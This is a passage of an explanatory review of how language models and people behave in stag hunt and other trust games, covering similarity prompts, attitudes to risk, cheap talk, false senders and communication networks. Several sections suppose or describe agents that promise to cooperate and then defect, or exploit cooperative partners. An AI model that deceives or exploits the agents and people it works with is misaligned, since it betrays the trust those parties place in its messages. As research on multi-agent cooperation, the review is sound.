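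These figures can't show whether the riskier payoffs changed the models' behaviour, and separate stag rates might not have shown it either. The riskier version raises the single-round threshold only from 67% to 75%, and the ten-round threshold from about 10% to 14%. A model that compares average payoffs would switch from stag to hare only if its confidence in its partner lay between the old and new thresholds.

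The paper reports large differences between models in a group of ten "cooperation" games, four of them prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. The rates also changed a lot between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. In most of these games a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, so a model that defects in them might still choose stag in a stag hunt. But if stag rates vary as much between generations, a result for one model would be a poor guide to how its successor plays.

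*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a more suitable measure, which placed the players' payoffs on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. If we apply it to the pair's total payoff in the hunters' table, two stag hunters score 1, two hare hunters score 0.2, and a mismatched pair scores 0. Almost all the models scored higher than people, but the published score averages the stag hunt with three other games.

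One of those three, the minimum-effort game, is close to a stag hunt, because high effort benefits a player only if everyone else makes it too. The models kept choosing effort levels that led to efficient results, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' steadiness. In a stag hunt, steadiness helps only if both players consistently choose the stag. In battle of the sexes, where players do best by taking turns, most models failed to coordinate.

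### Telling a model how similar its partner is

In August 2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reported on a single-round stag hunt played by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. Two players who both hunt stag get 5 points each, one who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and hunting hare always earns 3. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected score only if the partner is more than 60% likely to do the same. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. Some versions also gave a percentage, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the partner's decision-making was to the model's own, and said that the partner knew this too.

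The models usually hunted stag when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Low similarity scores made them hunt stag less often, while high scores made little difference. Claude was the most sensitive to the scores. It hunted stag less often at every score below 80% than it did with no information, but still at least half the time, even at 0%. GPT's rate moved up and down as similarity rose, which the researchers could not explain. With ten answers per score, a rate near 50% can have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so some of this movement may be noise.

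The similarity signal had the opposite effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time without the signal. When they received it, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. High similarity gave them a reason to cooperate that the game lacks. In a stag hunt, the models mostly cooperate without the signal, so its main effect is to discourage cooperation.

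The researchers also have a theory of how similarity should affect decisions. It assumes that if one player changes its action, a similar partner will make the same change with probability b. If both are hunting stag, neither gains by changing, because a hare is worth 3 and the stag is worth 5. If both are hunting hare, a player that switches to stag averages 5b, which is more than 3 when b is above 0.6. Hunting hare together therefore stops being an equilibrium when similarity is high, while hunting stag together remains one even when similarity is low. The theory explains why high similarity scores have little effect on models that already hunt stag, but not why low scores make them hunt stag less often.

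When explaining their choices in the prisoner's dilemma, many models treated a similarity score of 70% as a 70% chance that the partner would choose the same action as they did. They usually assumed the partner would defect the other 30% of the time. In a stag hunt, that guess is harder because a sensible partner could choose either action. The table shows how similar the partner must be for stag to be worthwhile under different guesses.

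| What the partner does when it doesn't match the model | Similarity needed for stag |
|---|---|
| Hunts hare, or does the opposite of the model | 60% |
| Hunts stag half the time | 20% |
| Hunts stag at least 60% of the time | None |

Some models seem to take "0% similar" to mean "will do the opposite". In chicken, Gemma always drove straight at 0% similarity, which makes sense only if the other driver will swerve. In a stag hunt, a model that reads the score this way should hunt hare when its partner is completely dissimilar.

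Claude's choices don't fit any one of these guesses well. At 70% similarity, hunting stag earns at least 3.5 points on average, while hunting hare earns 3, yet Claude hunted stag less often than it did with no information. Mild risk aversion could explain that. If the partner hunts stag exactly 70% of the time, subtracting 0.1 times the variance lowers the value of stag to 2.98, just below hare's 3. But at 0% similarity, a risk-averse agent that expected its partner to do the opposite would never hunt stag, and Claude did so at least half the time.

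The same similarity score gives a model less reason to hunt stag when there are more partners. If a hunt with these payoffs needed three players, and each of the other two matched the model independently with probability X, the chance that both did would be X². Stag would then require a similarity of about 77%, assuming that partners who don't match hunt hare. The models also cooperated less in a three-player public goods game than in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), which covers games in which a group faces a shared risk, cites similar evidence that 35 open models made decisions far from the best for the group in one such game.

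### Do the models avoid variable payoffs?

Telling a model to be cautious can make it choose the hare. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, models picked a target in 15 grid-world layouts. The prompt included the game's name, the payoffs (5 points for a joint stag hunt and 1 for a hare), and each hunter's distance from the stag and the nearest hare. The paper compares the models' answers with those of expert judges. The stag rates below, for prompts that don't mention risk, are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

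| Who chose | Share choosing stag |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% |
| Human participants | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% |
| Expert judges | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 37% |

The smallest model had the highest rate of "stag" answers, at 89%, but this is weak evidence of trust because it answered "stag" in almost every layout, including those where the judges chose the hare. It agreed with the judges no more often than chance would predict. The two larger models agreed with the judges much more often than the human participants did.

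The researchers then added "You are risk averse" or "You are risk seeking" to the prompt, and both larger models' choices shifted as expected. In the paper's example, the partner is one step from the stag and two from a hare. The sample answer is "Stag" without the added instruction and "Hare" with the risk-averse one.

Each condition had only 15 decisions, and the paper labels a model risk-averse if its hare choices outnumber its stag choices by more than a fifth of the total, so going from 8 hares to 10 is enough to change the label from neutral to risk-averse. The prompt also used the words "stag hunt", and many textbooks link the hare with caution. The models may have followed that association without weighing the odds, so the result shows that they can act out an attitude to risk, but not which attitude they have by default.

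The similarity experiments on the prisoner's dilemma offer better evidence about that. If a model assumes that its partner matches its choice with probability X and otherwise defects, then defecting yields 1 for certain, while cooperating yields 2 with probability X and otherwise nothing. A stag hunter faces the same kind of choice. The researchers also varied the payoffs, so we can check whether a larger spread made the models less likely to cooperate. The next table compares the calculated switching points with what Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did.

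| Cooperating pays | Defecting pays | Switching point if risk-neutral | Switching point if subtracting 0.1 × variance | Similarity at which the models cooperated almost fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 0 | 1 | 50% | 55% | 60–80% |
| 20 or 0 | 10 | 50% | 81% | Much the same |
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 20% | 31% | 10–30% |
| 10 or 0 | 1 | 10% | 32% | 10–30% |

Multiplying the payoffs by ten should have made an agent that dislikes variance wait for a much higher score before switching, but it had no clear effect. When Gemini was set to reason at greater length, it switched at 50%, as a risk-neutral agent would. These three models therefore show little sign of penalising variance. They might still penalise the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the payoffs, and a mild penalty could explain why they switched somewhat above 50% in the standard game. The prompt also gave them a number they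 could treat as the odds, whereas in an ordinary stag hunt a model has to judge its partner for itself.

Other measures of risk-taking are harder to apply to the stag hunt. In the April comparison, 20 of the 25 models scored very low on risk-taking in games of chicken. The safe action in chicken is also the cooperative one, so these models could be either cautious or cooperative. Questionnaires are no more reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that models rated activities as riskier than people do, but often showed less concern about taking part in them.

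### What could explain a high stag rate?

The five models in the August study hunted stag at high rates, but without a similarity signal they almost always defected in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Training may have taught them to prefer answers that sound cooperative, but if that fully explained the stag hunting, they should have cooperated in both games. The researchers had another model classify the reasoning behind the prisoner's dilemma choices, and it often found concern for the player's own payoff but seldom for the total. However, the prompt had asked for this focus, and a model's stated reasoning may not determine its choice.

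Cooperative training could matter more when the prompt doesn't set a selfish goal. In the April comparison's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, when its partner could no longer reward or punish it. Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost always defected in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperated 40% of the time in the April games. A stag hunt can't distinguish a model that cooperates out of habit from one that cooperates because it expects to gain, since both choose stag.

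Another possibility is that the model expects its partner to think as it does. The drop in stag rates at low similarity suggests that this expectation influences some models. When the researchers showed models one another's answers and explanations on standard tests, the models gave similarity scores between 62% and 99%. All of these scores exceed the 60% at which stag becomes the better choice in the August game, even if a partner that doesn't match always hunts hare. But expected similarity can't explain every case. GPT-5.4 mini defected in the prisoner's dilemma even when the prompt described the partner as 100% similar, because it treated the partner's decision as separate from its own. If it hunts stag, that is probably because it expects any sensible player to prefer a payoff of 5 to one of 3.

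Similarity scores raised cooperation in some models even when the scores were meaningless. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini and Claude cooperated more at high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but at 100% DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. When the prompt expressed similarity as a percentage of difference, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. A change in the stag rate after a message about similarity may therefore be a reaction to the word "similar" rather than a considered judgement about the partner.

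A model may also recognise the stag hunt and repeat a familiar answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that models may have seen their tests during training. The August study found signs of this in the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt only ranked the outcomes, without giving points, the models usually filled in the standard textbook payoffs, sometimes rescaled, and reasoned from those. A model can still recognise the stag hunt's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 when letters replace "stag" and "hare".

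Researchers have tested for such effects more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. *More at Stake* (2026) multiplies the prisoner's dilemma payoffs by ten different factors and runs the game on five models in five languages. It criticises the common practice of describing a model by one cooperation rate from one payoff table. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* describes an earlier project, FAIRGAME, which found that results in standard games depended on the model, the language and the character the model was told to play. The April comparison includes plans for versions with different stories, goals and personalities, but no large-scale runs of them.

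A stag hunt could separate these explanations if its story were unfamiliar and cooperating were worthwhile only when the other player was very likely to cooperate. Suppose two repair crews each earn 10 if both start a job, a crew that starts alone earns nothing, and a crew that stays home earns 9. A model that recognises the game and repeats the usual advice about mutual benefit would start the job, as would one that always picks the cooperative option. A model that compares average payoffs would start only if it were at least 90% sure the other crew would too. Comparing its choices when it is told that the other crew runs on the same model and when it is told that the crew runs on a different one would then show how much of its confidence comes from expecting a copy of itself.

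## Does communication help, and what happens when messages are false?

Communication can help a great deal if players speak before they choose and have nothing to gain by lying. Groups of language models that never hunted stag when they could not communicate did so almost every time once each could say a single word. One unreliable partner can make the hunt fail, but in the experiments so far, much of the damage came from the rules of the game rather than a loss of trust.

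### What is a promise to hunt stag worth?

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they don't directly affect payoffs and don't bind anyone. A hunter who says "stag" is still free to chase the hare. Farrell and Rabin (1996) pointed out in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still matter, because people respond to them and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. But any game with cheap talk also has an equilibrium in which the messages change nothing, because if listeners ignore every message, speakers have no reason to make them informative, and listeners then have no reason to pay attention.

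The economist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise to hunt stag may carry no information even when both players would like to hunt it. In the hunters' table, a hunter who plans to hunt stag gets 4 if the partner joins in and 0 otherwise. A hunter who plans to hunt hare gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. Either hunter does better if the partner hunts stag, so each will say "stag" whatever the plan, and the partner learns nothing from hearing it. Charness reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) that this argument convinced Harsanyi to drop payoff dominance in 1995.

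The argument depends on a hare hunter getting a higher payoff when the partner hunts stag (3) than when the partner hunts hare (2). If the two payoffs were equal, a hare hunter would gain nothing by persuading the partner to hunt stag, and so would have no reason to lie.

Farrell and Rabin recognized the strength of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still do a lot to help hunters coordinate on stag. A hunter who has not yet decided what to do, and who expects the partner to believe a promise to hunt stag, does best to keep it, because stag then pays 4 and hare pays 3. Farrell and Rabin call such a message *self-committing*. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is not self-committing, because the sender gains by breaking it when the partner believes it. Farrell had also suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if players choose their action before their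 message, but less clearly so if they choose the message first.

Messages can help even when some are false. Suppose half of all partners plan to hunt stag, and all of them say so. If every hare hunter also says "stag", the listener's belief that their partner will hunt stag stays at 1/2, below the hunters' threshold of 2/3. If only half of the hare hunters say it, the belief rises to exactly 2/3. In this case, talk can work in the hunters' table as long as at least half of the hare hunters don't say "stag".

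### Promises in the laboratory

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument on volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and in half the sessions both players first announced what they intended to do. Hunting stag earned 1,000 points if the partner also hunted stag and nothing otherwise. When a hare was worth 800 points whatever the partner did, announcements raised the rate of joint stag hunting from 2% to 70%. When a hare was worth 700 points if both hunted hare and 900 if the partner hunted stag, the rate rose only from 5.5% to 18.5%.

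A third version reversed the incentive, so that a hare hunter earned more when the partner also hunted hare. The table shows how often both players announced stag in each version, and how often both then hunted it.

| Hare's payoff if the partner hunts hare | Hare's payoff if the partner hunts stag | Pairs that both announced stag | Agreements that both kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 74% | 93% |
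| 700 | 900 | 65% | 25% |
| 900 | 700 | 25% | 72% |

In the second version, people promised to hunt stag almost as often as in the first, but they usually broke the promise. Even after both players had announced stag, only half of the choices were stag. Hunting stag was worthwhile only if a player was 87.5% sure that the partner would do the same. Given how others behaved, the best plan was to announce stag and hunt hare. In the third version, people were mostly honest, but about half of their announcements were for hare. Hunting hare together earned 900, nearly as much as hunting stag together, and many pairs settled for that.

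Charness got much better results with 252 participants in Barcelona, even though a hare was again worth more when the partner hunted stag. Only one player in each pair sent a message, on paper. Pairs hunted stag together 86% of the time with a message and 16% without one. Senders who promised stag kept their word 94% of the time, often enough to justify trusting them in all three versions of the game, whose thresholds ranged from 0.67 (the same as in the hunters' table) to 0.88.

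When senders had to choose an action before writing the message, joint stag hunting fell to 38%, much as Farrell had suggested. Some groups almost always hunted stag and others almost always hunted hare, and the overall result was not significantly different from play without messages under the strictest statistical test. Zultan (2013) later modelled this effect of timing by treating the sender as two selves, one that acts and one that sends the message.

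In a prisoner's dilemma, the participants in Barcelona promised to cooperate 79% of the time and kept about one promise in ten, so general honesty doesn't explain the gap between the two laboratories. Payoffs don't explain it either, because Charness also tried the second Manchester game with one-way messages, and 84% of pairs hunted stag together. Charness suggests that two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, that people may trust paper more than a computer screen, or that the two groups expected different things of each other.

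### One word among four language models

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* added messages to the four-player game in which stag yields 10 if everyone chooses it and hare always yields 3. The players were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Each game lasted three rounds, and before each round every agent broadcast one word to the others.

| Group | Stag rate without messages | Stag rate with messages |
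|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same model families | 52.2% | 100% |

In the groups made up of pairs, messages raised the average total from 17.9 points to the maximum of 30, and cut the standard deviation from 11.8 to zero. Most agents said "stag", which accounted for 73% of messages in the rounds where they cooperated. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

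Two features of the setup favoured communication. First, a hare hunter in this game gains nothing from other players' stag hunting, so Aumann's argument doesn't apply. The later language-model experiments with messages or public reports also gave hare a fixed payoff, so they can't show whether one word would be enough with the payoffs in the hunters' table. Second, agents spoke before they chose, and the prompt for the choice contained the four words but not the reasoning behind them, so an agent that had planned to deceive the others would not have seen its plan.

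The prompts with and without messages also differed in wording. The prompt without messages told agents to analyse "the risk of coordination failure". The prompts with messages told them to pick a word that would help them coordinate, and then asked whether the others' words signalled an intent to cooperate. Some of the jump from 0% to 96.7% may come from this difference in wording.

The paper contrasts messages with a training curriculum, in which the same four models played a series of games that began with short prisoner's dilemmas and ended with a ten-round public goods game where agents could pay to punish one another. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 summarised the strategic lessons, and the summary went into the agents' next prompts. Agents with the full curriculum averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27% less than the 211.7 earned by agents with no training. The lessons seem to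 have caused the drop, since agents that played the same games but received bland advice, such as to consider the options carefully, earned 251.1. The original lessons had recommended early defection in short games, and the agents applied this to a longer game where cooperation could have earned them more.

This comparison between messages and training was not fair, because the researchers never tried the curriculum on a stag hunt. In the public goods game, one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what agents could give but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, a fall of 31%. Other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. A contributor in that game gets back only 0.4 of each token, so a free rider gains by persuading others to contribute, and Aumann's argument applies in full. The untrained groups without messages differed by 27 tokens between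 the two experiments, so the 27% and 31% figures are only rough guides, but messages clearly did not improve payoffs in the game where the curriculum failed.

### A partner that always breaks its word

*Byzantine Cheap Talk*, the follow-up from June 2026, used the same game and the same four models, with five rounds per game and 20 games per condition. In some games, a simple program replaced one of the models. It always said "stag" and always hunted hare.

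With four honest models, the stag hunt succeeded in 77% of rounds. With one false sender it could not succeed, because all four players had to take part. The other three agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Judging by their written reasoning, they had noticed the betrayal, yet they chose stag half the time over the whole game. They averaged 1.5 points a round, when hunting hare throughout would have earned them 3.

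The false sender is more like a saboteur or a broken component than a liar with something to gain. It earned 3 points a round, but would have earned 10 whenever it kept its word and the others hunted too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models would treat a partner that lies for profit.

Another version of the program always said "stag" but hunted hare only half the time. The hunt succeeded in 12% of rounds, and the honest agents averaged 2.37 points. In this case, losing trust lowered their scores. If all three had kept hunting stag, the hunt would have succeeded half the time and they would have averaged 5 points a round, well above the 3 from hare. The paper reports that the unreliable agent earned 11% more than the others (2.64 points), but the margins of error, about 0.8 and 0.7 points, are too large to show that deception helped it. The unreliable agent and the honest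 agents all did worse than an agent that always hunted hare.

### Who hears whom

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* also restricted which messages each agent could see, this time with no false senders. Only some agents received an explanation of the restriction. The table gives the share of rounds in which the hunt succeeded.

| Communication network | Agents told who sees what | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
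| Everyone sees every message | 70% | 100% |
| Ring: each agent sees two neighbours' messages | 5% | 100% |
| Star: a central agent sees every message, and the rest see only the central agent's | 0% | 80% |

The paper concludes that agents stop cooperating because they know that some messages are hidden, not because they lack the information in them. There is good evidence that missing information is not the cause, since agents in the silent ring missed one partner's message and still hunted stag every time. It is less certain that knowing about hidden messages is the cause, because the prompt that explained the network also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The explanation and the question were not enough to stop the hunt by themselves, since the success rate was still 70% when everyone could see every message, but they may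 have made hidden messages seem more threatening.

The prompt for the uninformed agents also left out the number of players. An agent in the silent ring therefore couldn't tell that anyone was missing and would naturally assume it had heard from the whole group. Leaving out the player count may help even when no messages are hidden, because the success rate with every message visible was 100% without the count and 77% in the ordinary game with it. An operator could use this to get agents to cooperate, but the agents would do badly if an unseen partner did intend to hunt hare.

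In a final test, the researchers put the false sender into the star network. Honest agents hunted stag 13% of the time when the false sender was at the centre and 28% when it was not, compared with 50% when everyone could see every message. The paper describes this drop as further damage, although the honest agents earned more in the star (2.6 and 2.2 points a round, compared with 1.5) because the hunt was bound to fail and they gave up on it sooner.

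### When the action changes along with the report

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported on seven models playing in groups of identical copies. Agents took turns and reported their actions to the group, each with a confidence score and a one-sentence reason. The software picked some agents at random and reversed their choices. If one of these agents chose stag, the others saw a report of hare with a newly written reason, and the game counted the agent's choice as hare.

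The clearest results are for groups of five that needed three stag hunters. When the software reversed the choice of one agent in five, the hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds, the same rate the original choices would have produced. When it reversed four in five, the hunt succeeded in only 12% of rounds, though the original choices would have been enough in 78%.

Most of this collapse was mechanical, as we can see by counting the stag hunters that remain after the reversals:

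| Agents reversed | Stag hunters if all five choose stag | Stag hunters if all five choose hare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (20%) | 4 | 1 |
| 2 (40%) | 3 | 2 |
| 3 (60%) | 2 | 3 |
| 4 (80%) | 1 | 4 |

If the software reverses the choices of three or more agents, the stag hunt is certain to fail when everyone chooses stag and certain to succeed when everyone chooses hare. At 80% corruption, honest agents averaged 1.44 points a turn, less than the 2 they could have earned from hare. They would have averaged 3.03 if the software had carried out the same choices unchanged.

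The agents also became somewhat less willing to hunt stag as corruption increased. An agent that had seen only reports of stag was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had seen only reports of hare. But the reports were accurate about what partners did, because each reversal changed the action as well as the report. Only the reasons attached to the actions were invented. The experiment therefore resembles Mahadew and Shock's execution errors more than lying. To isolate the effect of false messages, researchers would have to alter the report without changing the action, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

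The study also had no matching five-agent groups without corruption, so we don't know how much difference the first reversed agent made. The 78% doesn't show what uncorrupted groups would have done, because later speakers had already read altered reports when they made their original choices. The prompt may also have kept willingness high by telling agents that their goal was to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, whereas the two studies with one-word messages told their agents to maximise their own scores.

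### Watching without talking

Agents can also learn about each other by watching. In November 2026, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* tested ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in a 20-round game where stag pays 20 if all ten choose it and hare pays 12. The agents could not send messages, but after each round they all learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had chosen hare. The researchers varied the number of links between agents from zero to 90, the maximum. Each link let one agent see another's past choices.

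The extra information made no reliable difference in the stag hunt. The group's total payoff, with each round counting 5% less than the one before, averaged 2,082 with no links and 2,408 with all 90, but showed no consistent trend across the seven levels tested. Changing who observed whom also made no clear difference. Four networks, each with 40 links, averaged between 2,428 and 2,536.

The paper attributes this to the agents coordinating almost perfectly even without links, which left nothing to improve. Its figures don't fit this explanation well. Ten agents would score about 1,540 by always hunting hare and about 2,566 by always hunting stag, and the groups without links scored only about halfway between. With 12 games at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

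A likelier reason for the weak effect is that the agents already had the most useful information. When a hunt needs all ten players, the number that chose hare last time shows how far the group is from success, and the links add only the identities of those players. Agents did tend to move towards the choices of those they could see, more strongly in the stag hunt than in any of the study's five other games. But they can copy uncooperative choices as well as cooperative ones. In the study's public goods game, agents copied low contributions, and the group's payoff fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 with all of them.

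## What does a result in a trust dilemma show about an agent?

A high stag rate shows that an agent was willing to take the risk in a particular game with a particular kind of partner, but not why. The agent may have been confident in its partner, fond of risk, or concerned about what the partner would get. It may also have recognised the game and repeated an answer it already knew. The reason matters because it affects how the agent would behave with a different partner or different payoffs.

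### Four agents with the same stag rate

Take four agents that all hunt stag in the hunters' table, where the belief threshold is 2/3:

- The confident agent thinks its partner is 75% likely to hunt stag.
- The risk-seeking agent thinks the partner is equally likely to do either, but its taste for risk (β = 0.5) lowers its threshold to 0.37.
- The caring agent has the same doubts, but adds half of the partner's payoff to its own, which lowers its threshold to 0.33.
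- The well-read agent has no view of its partner. It recognises a stag hunt and picks the answer that it has seen recommended.

Repeating this game would never distinguish them, but two further choices would help. In the first, the agent learns that its partner decides by tossing a fair coin. In the second, there is no partner, and a fair coin toss determines whether stag yields 4 or 0 and whether hare yields 3 or 2.

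| Agent | Unknown partner | Coin-tossing partner | Coin toss, no partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Stag | Hare | Hare |
| Risk-seeking | Stag | Stag | Stag |
| Caring | Stag | Stag | Hare |
| Well-read | Stag | Probably stag | Depends on whether it still sees a stag hunt |

The well-read agent needs a different kind of test, such as the story about the two repair crews.

### Measuring belief and attitude to risk

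A simple way to estimate an agent's belief is to vary the threshold and find where the agent switches. If stag yields 4 when the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, and hare always yields x, a risk-neutral agent that thinks its partner is 60% likely to hunt stag will switch to hare when x passes 2.4. But raising x also gives the partner more reason to choose hare, so the agent's belief may fall as x rises. An experimenter can avoid this by changing only the agent's own payoffs, and telling the agent that the partner's payoffs are unchanged and that the partner doesn't know about the change.

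The switching point depends on attitude to risk as well as belief. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, separated the two by pairing coordination games with a lottery. They tested 174 people in Frankfurt and Barcelona, mostly students, and added data from 86 people at a Mensa meeting in Cologne. Each participant chose repeatedly between a safe amount, from €1.50 to €15, and a gamble that paid €15 or nothing, and saw no results until the end. In the lottery, the gamble paid off with probability 2/3, while in the games it paid off if enough other members of the group also took it.

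The highest safe amount that a person turns down for a gamble is a rough measure of what the gamble is worth to them. These are the averages for groups of four in Frankfurt:

| Gamble | Highest safe amount turned down |
|---|---|
| Needs one of the three others | €9.27 |
| Lottery with a 2/3 chance | €7.56 |
| Needs two of the three others | €6.62 |
| Needs all three others | €4.88 |

Suppose someone values the lottery at €7.50 and the game that needs everyone at €4.50. A tester who ignored the lottery and assumed this person was risk-neutral would infer that they give the group a 30% chance of success, mistaking caution about money for distrust. But a risk-neutral person would have valued the lottery at €10. If the value this person places on money grows as a power of the amount, their valuation of the lottery implies a power of about 0.58, which raises the inferred chance to 49%.

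Heinemann and colleagues estimated beliefs in a similar way and compared them with the real chances of success. Most people were too pessimistic when success required a third of the others to join, and too optimistic when it required two-thirds or all of them. They also overlooked group size. When the safe amount was only €1.50 and everyone had to join, people in Frankfurt took the gamble about as often in large groups as in small ones, even though the chance of success was 37% for groups of four and 2% for groups of ten.

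Heinemann and colleagues argued that getting honest answers about people's beliefs requires a reward for accuracy, and that asking for a probability assumes their beliefs take that form. A reward also gives players a second stake in the outcome, so someone could hunt stag and forecast that their partner will hunt hare, as insurance. Asking a language model is easy, but the question might itself prompt reasoning about the partner. It is safer to ask in a separate run and to check whether asking changes the stag rate.

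Matched lotteries can also show whether people dislike depending on others in itself. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) compared a stag hunt with lotteries that had the same prizes and either known or unknown odds. Most participants were pessimistic about getting the good outcome in the stag hunt, but participants on average were indifferent to whether the uncertainty came from another person. *Social Interaction Promotes Risk Taking in a Stag Hunt Game* (Bolton, Feldhaus and Ockenfels, 2016) found that people were more willing to take the risk when the uncertainty came from a person. The two results conflict somewhat, but neither supports the idea that people avoid the stag because they dislike relying on others.

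### What people do in the same games

Human play would be a useful yardstick for artificial agents if people behaved consistently, but they don't. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants and then ran their own. In their main treatment, 70 students played 16 stag hunts side by side for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Hunting stag together always paid 90 and hunting hare together always paid 60. The other two payoffs varied, and in some games hare paid less when the partner hunted stag. Here are six of the 16 games:

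| Lone stag hunter gets | Partner who hunts hare gets | Threshold | Stag rate, round 1 | Stag rate, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 30 | 45 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 20 | 45 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 65 | 0.67 | 44% | 10% |
| 40 | 85 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 85 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

People generally hunted stag less when the threshold was higher, and this pattern grew stronger with experience. Risk dominance predicted their choices less well. Most people ended up hunting hare in the game with a threshold of 0.47, even though stag is risk-dominant there. When the threshold was 0.80, which makes hare risk-dominant, half were still hunting stag, perhaps because they lost only 20 points if they tried for the stag alone.

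The setting mattered as much as the payoffs. When Dal Bó and colleagues had people play only one of these games, with a threshold of 0.62, the stag rate rose with experience. When people played the same game as one of the 16, the rate fell to 20%. At the hunters' threshold of 0.67, the human stag rate was 10% in the last round of the 16-game experiment but 90% in the eighth round of a 1995 experiment by Straub, which had only ten participants. An agent could therefore look far more or far less trusting than people, depending on which experiment the tester used for comparison.

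#### Three games with the same threshold

In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001), Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck tested whether payoffs matter when the threshold stays the same. In all three games, hunting stag together paid 45, hunting it alone paid nothing, and the threshold was 0.80. For each game, eight groups of eight people played 75 rounds. The stag rates below come from the data that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, and the first row includes people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

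| Hare if partner hunts stag | Hare if partner hunts hare | Stag rate, round 1 | Stag rate, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 53% | 31% |

Battalio and colleagues' explanation was that people lose more points by choosing wrongly in the lower rows, so they respond more strongly to what their partners do. But hare also becomes safer down the table, as its two payoffs are 30 points apart in the first game and 5 apart in the last. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports an experiment that separated the two changes. Increasing the loss from a wrong choice had no effect when the relative spread of the payoffs stayed the same, but changing the relative spread had a large effect.

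The usual formula for aversion to variance doesn't fit this pattern, though the pattern looks like such aversion. To hunt stag, an agent that subtracts 0.01 times the variance from its expected payoff would need to be 88% sure that its partner would too in the first game, and 85% sure in the last. It should therefore hunt stag least in the first game, even though people hunted it most there. People may instead have noticed how little there was to gain in the last game. Two hare hunters who switched to stag together would each gain 33 points in the first game and only 5 in the last.

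Groups with identical payoffs also diverged. By round 8 of the middle game, the number of stag hunters in a group of eight ranged from one to seven. Each group's early choices shaped its later ones, so 64 people in eight groups provide much less evidence than 64 independent people would. The same applies to agents that play repeatedly in groups.

#### Does measured risk aversion predict who hunts stag?

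Dal Bó and colleagues found little effect of risk aversion. In a second treatment, they paid 70 more students in chances of winning $35 instead of in money, and each point added one percentage point to a student's chance. Someone who wants the best chance of the prize should then maximise average points, however cautious they are about money. If risk aversion had been keeping people from choosing stag, this change should have raised the stag rate. Play differed significantly from the main treatment in three of the 16 games in the first round, and in none by the last round.

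Heinemann and colleagues found that Frankfurt participants who turned down more money to play the lottery also turned down more to play the coordination games, about €0.80 more for every extra €1.50. *Risk preferences, responsibility, and self-monitoring in a Stag Hunt* (2017) also reports that risk-averse people made the riskier choice less often.

These findings are compatible. Cautious people may hunt stag less often than bold people do because they expect others to be cautious too, and paying them in lottery tickets wouldn't change that expectation. Some of the link in Heinemann and colleagues' data may also arise because people treat similar-looking lists in similar ways. Measured caution therefore helps predict which people in a group will hunt stag, but there is less reason to think removing it would get the whole group to cooperate.

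### People paired with machines

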